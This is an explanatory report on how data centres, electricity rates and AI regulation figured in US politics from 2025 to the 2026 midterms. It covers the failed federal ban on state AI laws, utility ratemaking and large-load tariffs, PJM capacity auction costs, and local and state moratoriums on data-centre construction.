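# AI in the 2026 US midterm elections: data centres, electricity bills and warnings of catastrophe

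## Who decides on data centres, electricity rates and AI rules

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress on 3 November 2026. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reported that the party won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. Candidates for offices from the Senate to state utility boards had campaigned on the data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI), who pays for their electricity and, late in the campaign, whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

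A data centre is a building full of computers, and those built for AI can draw as much electricity as a city. Data centres used about 4.7 per cent of US electricity in 2024, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). A Department of Energy study estimates that the share will reach 9.5 to 15.3 per cent by 2030, though such forecasts are uncertain because developers announce many projects they never build. According to Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms*, most candidates talked less about remedies than about electricity as another rising cost, alongside housing and food. The remedies a candidate could deliver depended heavily on the office they sought.

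### What each office can do

Voters filled 35 Senate seats, according to *2026 Election Results* (Scott, 2026), and every House seat. They also chose 36 governors and thousands of state legislators.

Towns, cities and counties set the zoning rules for what can be built on a plot of land, and a developer who wants to build a data centre on farmland usually needs the local board to rezone it. Residents can sometimes vote on the decision directly through a ballot measure. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counted thirteen states with a direct vote on data centres in November 2026. In Ohio, some measures set zoning rules, while others challenged a rezoning or amended a city's charter. A local refusal can stop a project, but it applies only within that jurisdiction, so the developer can try the next county.

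Large projects also need permits from state agencies, which governors run. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order pausing environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts (MW) or more, as ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers* describes. Three weeks later Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, wrote to the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ordering a pause until they had audited every data centre waiting for a grid connection. Neither governor needed a vote of the legislature, but both orders were temporary, and a lasting rule would normally require a statute.

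State legislatures control the tax breaks for data centres. The most common is a sales tax exemption on servers and other equipment, which is worth a lot because data centres buy servers by the thousand and replace them every few years. Forty states offer some kind of subsidy, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) by CBPP, a think tank that wants the subsidies repealed. Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year, and at least 14 states do not disclose the cost. Lawmakers in at least 25 states proposed cuts in 2026. Eight states passed them, and only Maine repealed all its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programmes, a weaker step that a successor can undo.

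The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, rejects the word "subsidy" for the exemptions. NTU's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (2026) defends them as the normal way to treat business equipment, which states almost always exempt from sales tax. The usual reason is that a tax on a company's tools becomes part of the price of what it sells, which the state then taxes again. This is a fair objection to the label, but it does not settle whether a state short of money should keep the exemption.

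Each state's public utility commission approves what utilities charge, which makes it the most important office for electricity bills, though it is also one of the most obscure. Ten states elect their commissioners, and nine of those held elections in 2026, for 14 seats according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. Georgia's was the only one of the nine commissions whose party control could change, according to Ballotpedia's *Nine states are holding public utility commission elections this year* (2026). Governors appoint the commissioners in 38 states, according to Pomerantz's *These governors won the ratepayer revolt election. They ran on utility accountability* (2026), and Ballotpedia found that 29 of those states were electing a governor. Candidates for governor who promise to cut bills would therefore have to do so mostly through appointments, which can take years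 because commissioners generally serve fixed, staggered terms.

Some candidates campaigned against data centres while running for offices with almost no authority over them. The Texas agriculture commissioner runs farm and rural programmes and has no vote on zoning or electricity rates. The Democrat who won the post had offered support to communities fighting data centres, but the office can give them little more than a public platform.

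Federal officials have limited control over any one data centre. The Federal Power Act leaves most decisions about where to put power plants to the states, and state or local governments usually handle permits for energy equipment on a data centre's own site. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power markets and long-distance transmission lines, except across most of Texas, whose grid does not trade with its neighbours. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting very large customers. In the same announcement, it left states to stop costs from shifting between retail customers. States also keep control of siting and construction, and of who may sell power to a data centre, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). FERC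 still affects household bills because it sets the price of transmission, which generally passes straight into the rates that households pay.

Congress could change who decides. By September 2026 members had introduced at least a dozen bills to make large customers cover their own electricity costs, and two that would halt data centre construction nationwide. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Democrats' new majorities fall short of both thresholds.

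President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 called on AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" the energy they need and to pay its full cost. The administration said more than 300 organisations had joined by August. Lawson and colleagues point out that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism, so whether a company's promise protects household bills depends on how the state commission calculates rates.

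### How a utility turns costs into rates

States give most electric utilities a local monopoly and in return approve their prices. Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, sets out the three steps. Regulators identify the utility's costs, divide them among classes of customers such as households and factories, and then set prices that bring in each class's share. The costs include day-to-day spending on fuel, wages and purchased power, and also the power plants, lines and substations that the utility has paid for. On the money tied up in those assets regulators allow a return, a percentage that pays the company's lenders and shareholders. Leaving the classes aside for a moment, the average rate is:

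average rate = (running costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × value of assets) ÷ electricity sold

The return is one reason many candidates voiced suspicion about utility profits. A utility earns it on what it builds and normally earns nothing extra on fuel. A customer that requires new plants and lines therefore benefits the utility's shareholders, whether or not it benefits other customers.

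In an invented example, a utility owns assets worth $3,000 million, and regulators allow a return of 7 per cent, or $210 million a year. Running costs, depreciation and taxes come to another $790 million, so the utility recovers $1,000 million a year. It sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, roughly what a million American homes use. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so the average rate is 10 cents per kWh. Then a data centre opens and buys 2 TWh a year, a constant draw of about 230 MW. The new rate depends on what the utility must spend to serve it.

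| Invented case | Yearly cost to recover | Electricity sold | Average rate per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1,000 million | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| Serving it costs $150 million | $1,150 million | 12 TWh | 9.6 cents |
| Serving it costs $200 million | $1,200 million | 12 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| Serving it costs $300 million | $1,300 million | 12 TWh | 10.8 cents |

The break-even cost is $200 million because 2 TWh brings in that much at the old rate of 10 cents per kWh. If serving the data centre costs less, it helps pay for poles and wires the utility already owned, and if it costs more, other customers make up the difference. So the industry can be right that data centres spread fixed costs at some utilities, and critics can be right that they raise bills at others. A utility with idle power plants is likely to be near the top of the table, and one that must build a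 gas plant and a transmission line near the bottom. Results so far have varied by region in much this way.

The example is too optimistic in two ways. Regulators reset rates only every few years, and the utility keeps any surplus from new sales until then, so the fall to 9.6 cents is not automatic. The example also assumes that one company owns everything from the power plant to the meter, but in much of the country power plants compete, and a regional market sets the wholesale price of power. New demand in these markets can raise the price for everyone in the region, including customers of a utility that serves no data centres. In some regions it also raises the cost of capacity auctions, in which the grid operator pays power plants to be available in future years.

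### Special rates for very large customers

Everyone in the table pays the average rate. Regulators can instead put the data centre in its own rate class and charge it the extra cost. In the case where serving the data centre costs $300 million, it pays about $217 million at the average rate of 10.8 cents, and other households and businesses cover the remaining $83 million. If regulators charge the data centre 15 cents, it pays the full $300 million and everyone else stays at 10 cents.

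Charging a data centre exactly what it costs to serve can also work in its favour. If that cost is $150 million, its own rate would be 7.5 cents, and households would stay at 10 cents instead of dropping to 9.6 under a common rate. Households do better if the data centre pays its own cost or the average, whichever is higher. When power is plentiful, having a data centre "pay its own way" is less generous to households than it sounds.

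A data centre may also never open, or may close early. Suppose that $200 million of the $300 million is the yearly cost of new plants and lines. The utility stops buying the extra fuel, but it still has to recover the $200 million, now from the original 10 TWh of sales. The rate rises to 12 cents, higher than any rate in the table. The risk is real. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Goldman Sachs that expected only 50 to 60 per cent of the data-centre capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

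Special price schedules for these customers, known as large-load tariffs, set contract terms as well as prices. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025) lists the terms that AEP Ohio, a utility, sets for data centres of 25 MW and above. The customer signs a 12-year contract, with the first four years for building up to full demand. It must have a strong credit rating or provide cash, collateral or a guarantee. It must also give three years' written notice before leaving, and if it leaves early it faces an exit charge tied to 36 months of minimum payments. Other utilities have copied much of this. Utility Dive reported that by 17 August 2026 a tracker run by the energy-data company Halcyon held 264 filings for tariffs covering data centres, factories and other large users. Utilities once set the threshold at 5, 10 or 25 MW, but more recent tariffs start at 50 MW or more,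 according to Utility Dive, which leaves a 40 MW data centre on ordinary terms.

These tariffs protect households best when it is clear who caused a cost. Kury gives the example of a 50-yard line from a substation to a new data centre, which the data centre should pay for. The cost of upgrading the substation is harder to assign because the whole neighbourhood uses it. Regulators often divide shared costs by each customer class's demand at the moment when the system is busiest. A data centre that can predict that moment may avoid much of the charge by cutting its consumption for an hour, as cryptocurrency miners have done in Texas, but a family running air conditioning cannot easily do the same.

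Households are also poorly represented when commissions divide up the costs. Utilities, factories and data-centre companies send experts to argue for their own interests. Nearly every state has a consumer advocate, but many must represent all customers equally, which can bar them from arguing for shifting costs from one group to another.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a data centre's cost. OPB's *As electricity costs rise, everyone wants data centers to pick up their* (2026) reports that some consumer advocates want to include the higher prices of power, gas and grid equipment that the industry's demand causes. A single utility's tariff does not cover those increases, because they arise in markets the utility does not run. Oregon has a law meant to protect smaller customers from data centres' power costs, and an advocacy group there was still fighting the state's largest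 utility over how to apply it. The meaning of a candidate's promise that data centres will "pay their fair share" depends mostly on accounting choices like these.

### Rules for AI itself

State legislatures can regulate what an AI model may do, as they regulate other products, but zoning boards and utility commissions cannot. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. It can replace the state laws with a national standard or override them without replacing them, and people who favour one approach may firmly oppose the other. A president has little power to preempt state laws without a statute to rely on.

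Here too the Trump administration relied on companies' promises. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes an accord of 29 September 2026 that emphasised safeguards run by the companies, with outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord created no regulator, and one with its own legal powers would require an act of Congress.

That makes seats in Congress valuable to anyone with a stake in AI rules, and both the industry and its critics spent money on the 2026 races through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. An individual can give a candidate's campaign only a few thousand dollars per election. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump.

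### Three meanings of "moratorium"

People in these arguments used "moratorium" or "pause" for three policies that have little in common.

A construction moratorium is a temporary halt on permits for new data centres, imposed by a town, county, state or the federal government. Data centres that are already open can keep operating. New York's moratorium was to last up to a year while officials wrote rules. The two bills in Congress set no end date and would keep the halt in place until new laws ensured, among other things, that data centres did not raise other customers' electricity costs.

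The ban on state AI laws was a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters and opponents also called it a moratorium, but it would have restricted state legislatures and given companies more freedom. A politician could therefore oppose it and support a moratorium on companies without contradiction.

A development slowdown is a deliberate delay in building more capable AI models. It would bind the few companies that make frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, wherever their computers are. It could leave electricity bills unchanged, since data centres would still be running existing models. A construction moratorium in one state would do little to slow frontier development, because companies can build elsewhere and train stronger models on the machines they already have. A long nationwide moratorium would begin to overlap with a development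 slowdown, because it would eventually limit the supply of computing power.

Advocates of a slowdown usually cite catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass deaths or an irreversible loss of human control. "Existential" risk is the narrower category of threats to humanity's survival. An engineered disease that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

A candidate can object to data centres without considering warnings of AI catastrophe. The complaint about bills does not depend on how capable AI will become, and it arguably gets stronger if AI disappoints, because other customers would then pay for half-used power plants through their rates. Similarly, a well-designed electricity tariff does not help someone who fears losing control of AI, since a data centre that pays all its costs can train a dangerous model as easily as one that does not. A candidate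 with that fear might even welcome new data centres for ordinary uses, provided the law restrained the most capable models.

Concerns about data centres and electricity bills also fall to different offices than concerns about an AI catastrophe. A county commissioner can refuse a data centre but can do almost nothing about the model a company then trains in another state. A senator can vote for limits on frontier AI but has no vote on household electricity rates, which the state commission sets.

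## 2025: the failed ban on state AI laws and the first elections about power bills

Congress had passed no general AI law by early 2025, so most new AI rules came from state legislatures. House Republicans set out to stop these state rules. On 11 May 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of the year's budget bill, which contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. An amendment to remove the ban failed, and the committee approved the text three days later (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*).

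The ban would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", according to National Law Review. Automated decision systems could include software that sorts job applications, so the ban would have applied to much more than chatbots. It included no federal rules to replace the state and local ones.

Supporters of the ban wanted to spare companies from following fifty sets of rules. The Washington Times (2025) reported a count of more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in a year, mostly by state legislators. House Republicans worried that foreign governments were already writing the world's AI rules. They also argued that American firms needed the freedom to compete with China.

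The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the ban by then exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose vote alone could have defeated the bill, voted for it and said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

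A budget bill is exempt from the filibuster, so a simple majority of the Senate can pass it. But Senate rules require each provision to affect federal spending or revenue, which a plain ban on state laws would not do. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore rewrote the ban on 5 June. Under the new version, a state that wanted certain federal broadband funds would have to suspend its AI laws for ten years.

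The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The bill added $500 million to it, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that the condition could affect states' participation in the whole programme. Rural states, many of them Republican, had the most to lose.

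### Why Republicans opposed it

Democrats were united against the ban. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so four defectors were enough to remove it.

A majority of Republican governors signed a letter to Congress opposing the ban, according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the effort. The governors had a fairly direct interest, because Congress proposed to suspend laws that they had signed and their states enforced, with nothing to replace them. Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied to have the ban removed. Other Republicans who opposed it cited deepfakes (realistic AI-made impersonations), lost jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup (2025).

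Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's leading Republican opponent in the Senate. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation, and a federal child-safety bill she had co-written had stalled in the House. According to Inside Privacy, Blackburn argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's safety and consumer privacy. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some of these laws. She then withdrew from the agreement, citing "problems with the language". Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

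Blackburn and Cantwell then offered an amendment to delete the ban, joined by Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against.

That count exaggerates how unpopular the ban was among senators. The 99 included Cruz, who had spent the weekend trying to save it. Once the compromise collapsed, Republicans had little to gain by defending a provision that was going to lose. The ban clearly lacked a majority, but nobody knows how many votes short it was. Its Republican opponents also did not present themselves as rebels against Trump. Sanders called the result a "monumental win" for Republican governors and for the president's bill, which could now pass without the ban.

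### Georgia's vote on electricity regulators

Four months later, electricity bills were a leading issue in three statewide campaigns. Georgia's Public Service Commission, which sets electricity and gas rates, had five members, all Republicans. On 4 November 2025 Democrats won both of the seats on the ballot. These were the least prominent offices contested in the three campaigns, and the margins were the largest.

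In the official count, Democrat Alicia Johnson beat Tim Echols by 980,470 votes to 582,400 (62.7 per cent to 37.3), and Democrat Peter Hubbard beat Fitz Johnson by 982,156 to 578,474 (62.9 per cent to 37.1), according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025). An audit changed no candidate's total by more than two votes. Democrats had not won a state-level office in a statewide Georgia election since 2006, according to Fortune (2025).

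Both incumbents had voted for six rate increases in about two years. PowerLines' *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners* estimates that these raised bills by 33 per cent, or about $500 a year for an average household. PowerLines campaigns for changes to utility regulation, but the six increases are undisputed. A federal judge had delayed the commission's elections for three years (Axios, *2025 elections*, 2025), so the increases reached voters' bills before they had a say.

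The Democrats promised lower bills and said that households should not pay for data centres. Hubbard, a clean-energy advocate, argued that solar power and batteries would meet the new demand more cheaply than gas plants. The incumbents replied that they had frozen Georgia Power's base rates until 2028 and let the utility set special terms for customers above 100 megawatts (MW). Both sides agreed that data centres should pay for the infrastructure they require, so voters had to decide whom they trusted to apply that principle. The Georgia Public Service Commission (2025) still described this as its aim after the election.

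Much of the increase in bills that angered voters came from fuel costs and the new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant, which ran far over budget. Data centres were probably not the main cause, so the election result is better evidence of anger over bills than of opposition to data centres.

Turnout was also only 30 per cent of the previous year's presidential vote, and the contests shared the ballot with city elections, which may have drawn more Democrats than usual. But Trump had carried Georgia by about two points in 2024, and low turnout alone seems unlikely to explain a 25-point Democratic lead. Johnson and Hubbard took office in January 2026 as a minority of two, so the commission's majority was at stake again that November.

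### The governor's races in New Jersey and Virginia

In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, beat the Republican Jack Ciattarelli by about 14 points. Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs on her first day and to freeze rates. Household bills had jumped by roughly 17 to 20 per cent in June 2025. Sherrill mainly blamed the regional grid operator, while Ciattarelli blamed the outgoing Democratic governor's clean-energy policies and promised to leave the regional carbon market. Data centres came up as one of several sources of demand.

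Candidates in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, mentioned them much more directly. Abigail Spanberger, the Democrat, said data centres should pay their fair share of energy costs. Her Republican opponent, Winsome Earle-Sears, blamed the state's clean-energy law for high bills. Spanberger won by about 15 points. In a state legislative district on the edge of the cluster, the Democrat John McAuliff made data centres a main theme and unseated a Republican.

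Both governors-elect did eight to ten points better than Kamala Harris had done against Trump in their states a year earlier. Much of that could be the usual swing against a president's party. In Georgia's utility commission elections, the same comparison gives a swing of about 28 points. The larger swing suggests that power bills influenced some voters, since rates are nearly all that a utility commissioner decides. But turnout was far lower and voters knew little about the candidates, which could also explain some of the difference.

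### What the PJM auctions added to bills

New Jersey and Virginia are in the PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC. Georgia is outside PJM, so PJM's prices cannot explain the result there.

PJM's capacity auctions set prices in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists the results. Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM, estimates how much of each year's total comes from data centres.

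| Year of delivery, from June | Price per MW-day | Auction total | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The ninefold jump began reaching customers in June 2025, five months before the elections. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion, or 46.2 per cent, of the cost of the four expensive auctions to data centres.

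To estimate how much data centres added to the cost, the monitor removes existing and forecast data centres from expected demand, calculates what the auction would have cost without them, and subtracts that from the actual total. The difference is large because every plant that clears the auction receives the same price, so when extra demand raises the price, PJM pays more for every megawatt it buys. In the latest auction, PJM bought 138,318 MW at $325 per MW per day for 365 days, for a total of $16.4 billion.

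Data centres pay for capacity too, so the $6.3 billion is not a transfer from households to them. PJM also points out that the total customers pay differs from the auction total, because some utilities own their plants or have fixed-price contracts.

The percentages in the table shrink even though the data-centre demand that the forecasts added to existing load rose from 4,654 MW to 16,436 MW over the same four auctions. A price cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, has limited how far that demand can raise the price. The monitor estimated that the 2026/27 auction would have cost $3.2 billion more without the cap, according to Utility Dive.

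Data centres have so far had a noticeable but modest effect on household bills. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. The monitor estimates that it would have cost $103.40 without the data centres' effect on capacity prices, or about 1.1 cents less per kilowatt-hour. A home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more a month if its utility passed on the full difference. The estimate excludes any effect of data centres on the price of energy itself or on transmission, so the full amount is probably higher.

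Wholesale power had cost $76.16 a year earlier, and data centres did not cause the whole increase. More than half of it came from energy rather than capacity. Energy was exceptionally expensive in January 2026, at $155 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 to $48 from March to June.

Some analysts put more of the blame on PJM. For the 2025/26 auction, PJM changed how it rates power plants, counting a coal plant at 75 per cent of its capacity instead of 88, according to RTO Insider, and several coal plants retired. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimated that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This does not necessarily contradict the monitor. When supply is barely sufficient, either slightly less demand or slightly more supply would sharply lower the price, so two causes can each account for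 most of the same increase. The monitor also says that data centres did not cause the whole increase.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction was for data centres not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, wants PJM to buy capacity for data centres in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. He told Utility Dive that under the current rules technology companies could not keep their March 2026 pledge to protect other customers, even if they wanted to.

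High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants but have so far attracted few. The July 2026 auction brought in 525 MW from new and upgraded plants and fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability target. PJM warns that the price cap can discourage investment. Investors also hesitate because nobody knows how much data-centre demand will appear, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

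Late in 2026, utilities began to lower their forecasts for large customers. PJM had planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW to cover the shortfall, but analysts said it might now need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Two weeks after the midterms, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They said that going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

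### Why growing demand has lowered rates elsewhere

Across the country as a whole, however, states where electricity use grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Ryan Wiser and other researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, reported this in a 2025 journal article that allowed for other influences, such as wildfire costs and state renewable-energy rules. They found that 10 per cent more demand went with an average price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, probably because the fixed costs of the grid were spread over more sales.

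The finding is a correlation, and it concerns the average price across all customers. That average can fall without helping households if a new data centre pays a lower rate than they do. The laboratory's 2026 update gives some reason to worry about this. Before adjusting for inflation, residential rates rose by 33 per cent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 26 per cent for commercial customers, the class that usually includes data centres, according to Utility Dive. After adjusting for inflation, the national average for all customers was only about 3 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2019, but most of that increase came in 2025 alone, when the average rose by 2.6 per cent.

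The two sets of findings are consistent because they cover different periods and places. Until 2024, most of the country had spare power plants. PJM's auctions since then show that its region has run short, so a new customer raises the price of capacity for everyone. The state comparison ends before the first high capacity prices reached bills. In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) wrote in December that the effect of data centres "could go either way". The effect depends on spare capacity and on whether regulators charge data centres for the costs they add. A candidate in New Jersey therefore had better grounds for blaming data centres for higher bills than one in a state with idle plants.

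### The December 2025 executive order

In the autumn, House Republican leaders tried to revive the ban on state AI laws through the annual defence bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gives four reasons for acting before Congress does: fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, some states force "ideological bias" into models, some regulate beyond their borders, and the United States is in a race with its adversaries. The only state law it names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

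The order relies mainly on lawsuits and withholding federal money. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of the BEAD broadband money, the same programme the Senate had tried to use. The order also directed federal agencies to consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its law.

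The Federal Communications Commission was also told to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission was told to explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

None of these measures cancels a state law. The task force has to sue and win. One of its main arguments, that states are burdening interstate commerce, became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that affected farmers in other states. The broadband penalty applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and Congress wrote the terms of that programme. Judges may also consider that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a similar condition. The two commissions can override states only where Congress has given them the power,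 and it is doubtful that Congress has done so for AI models.

The order acknowledges that a lasting national standard has to come from Congress, and it told White House advisers to draft one. Their draft was not to override state laws on child safety, the government's own use of AI or data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The child-safety exemption addressed one of Blackburn's objections, and the infrastructure exemption would leave states free to restrict data centres. But the exemptions apply only to the draft legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law in the meantime.

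## January to August 2026: proposals to halt data-centre construction

Trump's December order did not stop towns or states from restricting data centres, and many tried to in 2026. Some councils and legislators went beyond new zoning conditions or electricity rates and proposed a temporary halt to data-centre construction. By March there was also a bill in Congress to halt construction, which dealt with the dangers of AI at least as much as with the data centres themselves.

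### Town and county moratoriums

Nobody has a reliable national count of local construction moratoriums. The DIGS Lab at the University of Virginia keeps a database of data-centre policies. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*, by the lab's project lead (Bridges, 2026), reported in June that officials in towns, states and Congress had proposed at least 20 moratoriums in total since 2025. That is a minimum, since the lab reviewed about 700 policies of every kind and could hardly have covered every council. In mid-May, HotHardware's *70% of Americans Oppose Local Data Centers*, drawing on The Washington Post, had already put the number of places with a moratorium in the dozens. They included suburbs, small towns and rural townships, among them DeKalb County in Georgia, Aurora in Colorado, Norton in Ohio and Howell Township in Michigan.

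Local moratoriums tend to be short. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). St. Charles County, Missouri, had approved a six-month moratorium in July. In Memphis, a proposed 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5 on 20 October.

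The Memphis draft, Substitute Ordinance 5982, lists the equipment that a large data centre may need, including backup generators, substations, battery storage and cooling systems, and the possible effects on wastewater, traffic, emergency services, noise, vibration and air quality. The rule that imposes a moratorium can be much simpler. Edmond, Oklahoma, stopped accepting rezoning and building-permit applications to build, expand or operate data centres in the city, and set an end date for the pause.

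Officials generally say they will use a moratorium to gather information and write rules. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) points out that they can draw on existing guidance. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which contains Cleveland, published recommendations for its towns in May. They include advice on recognising a data centre when the permit application describes it vaguely, for example as "light industrial".

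Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and this secrecy helps explain why residents wanted a pause. According to Bridges, it took a legal fight to reveal that a proposed Google data centre in Botetourt County, Virginia, might use between 2 million and 8 million gallons of water a day. In St. Charles, Missouri, a dispute over a non-disclosure agreement led to a project being cancelled.

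Some places went straight to permanent rules. Loudoun and Fairfax counties in Virginia used to allow data centres "by right", meaning a project that met the zoning code needed no special approval. Both now require a special permit, with studies and a public hearing. Warrenton, also in Virginia, removed data centres from its list of permitted uses, which amounts to a ban with no end date.

### Maine's bill and the governor's veto

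State legislators took up the idea in the winter, and by 4 February at least six states had moratorium bills, according to *States Consider Pumping The Brakes On Data Centers* (Innis, 2026). By August at least 15 states had introduced or considered a moratorium or something similar, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). Georgia's House Bill 1012 would have stopped counties and cities from issuing data-centre permits until 1 March 2027, except for approvals issued before July 2026, according to CoStar's *Maine nears tighter oversight of energy-intensive data centers*. None of these bills had become law by mid-July, though Maine's came closest.

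Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport who co-chaired the legislature's energy committee, sponsored the Maine bill, LD 307. Under the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, no town or state agency could accept an application or issue a permit for a data centre of 20 MW or more before 1 November 2027. A data centre running constantly at 20 MW uses about as much electricity as 17,500 American homes. A new council would study the effects on ratepayers, the grid and the environment and report by 1 February 2027, which would give the next legislature nine months to legislate on the findings before the halt expired.

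The bill had no exemptions, and it eventually failed for that reason. The committee had also produced a second version, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which had the same size threshold and end date but allowed exemptions for projects already under way. A developer could apply to the state's Public Utilities Commission if it already controlled the site and had either a binding grid connection agreement or written confirmation from the utility that the site had enough power without upgrades that other customers would pay for. The commission would then have to find that the project would not materially raise electricity or gas rates or harm local water supplies. This work would have cost the commission about $200,000 in consulting fees.

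Sachs herself proposed adding an exemption process on 6 April, but the House rejected it by 115 votes to 29, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307* (2026). The bill, still without exemptions, passed its next House vote that day by 82 to 62. At least 47 members who voted for the moratorium must therefore have voted against the exemptions, joining Republicans who opposed the whole bill. The bill won final passage on 14 April, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, with nearly all Democrats in favour.

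Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" because of what large data centres had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states. But she objected that the bill would stop a $550 million project in Jay, a town whose paper mill closed in 2023. The mill had made up about 22 per cent of the town's tax base. Mills expected the data centre to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and said it would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. Jay had spent two years on the project, and Mills wrote that she would have signed the bill with an exemption for it.

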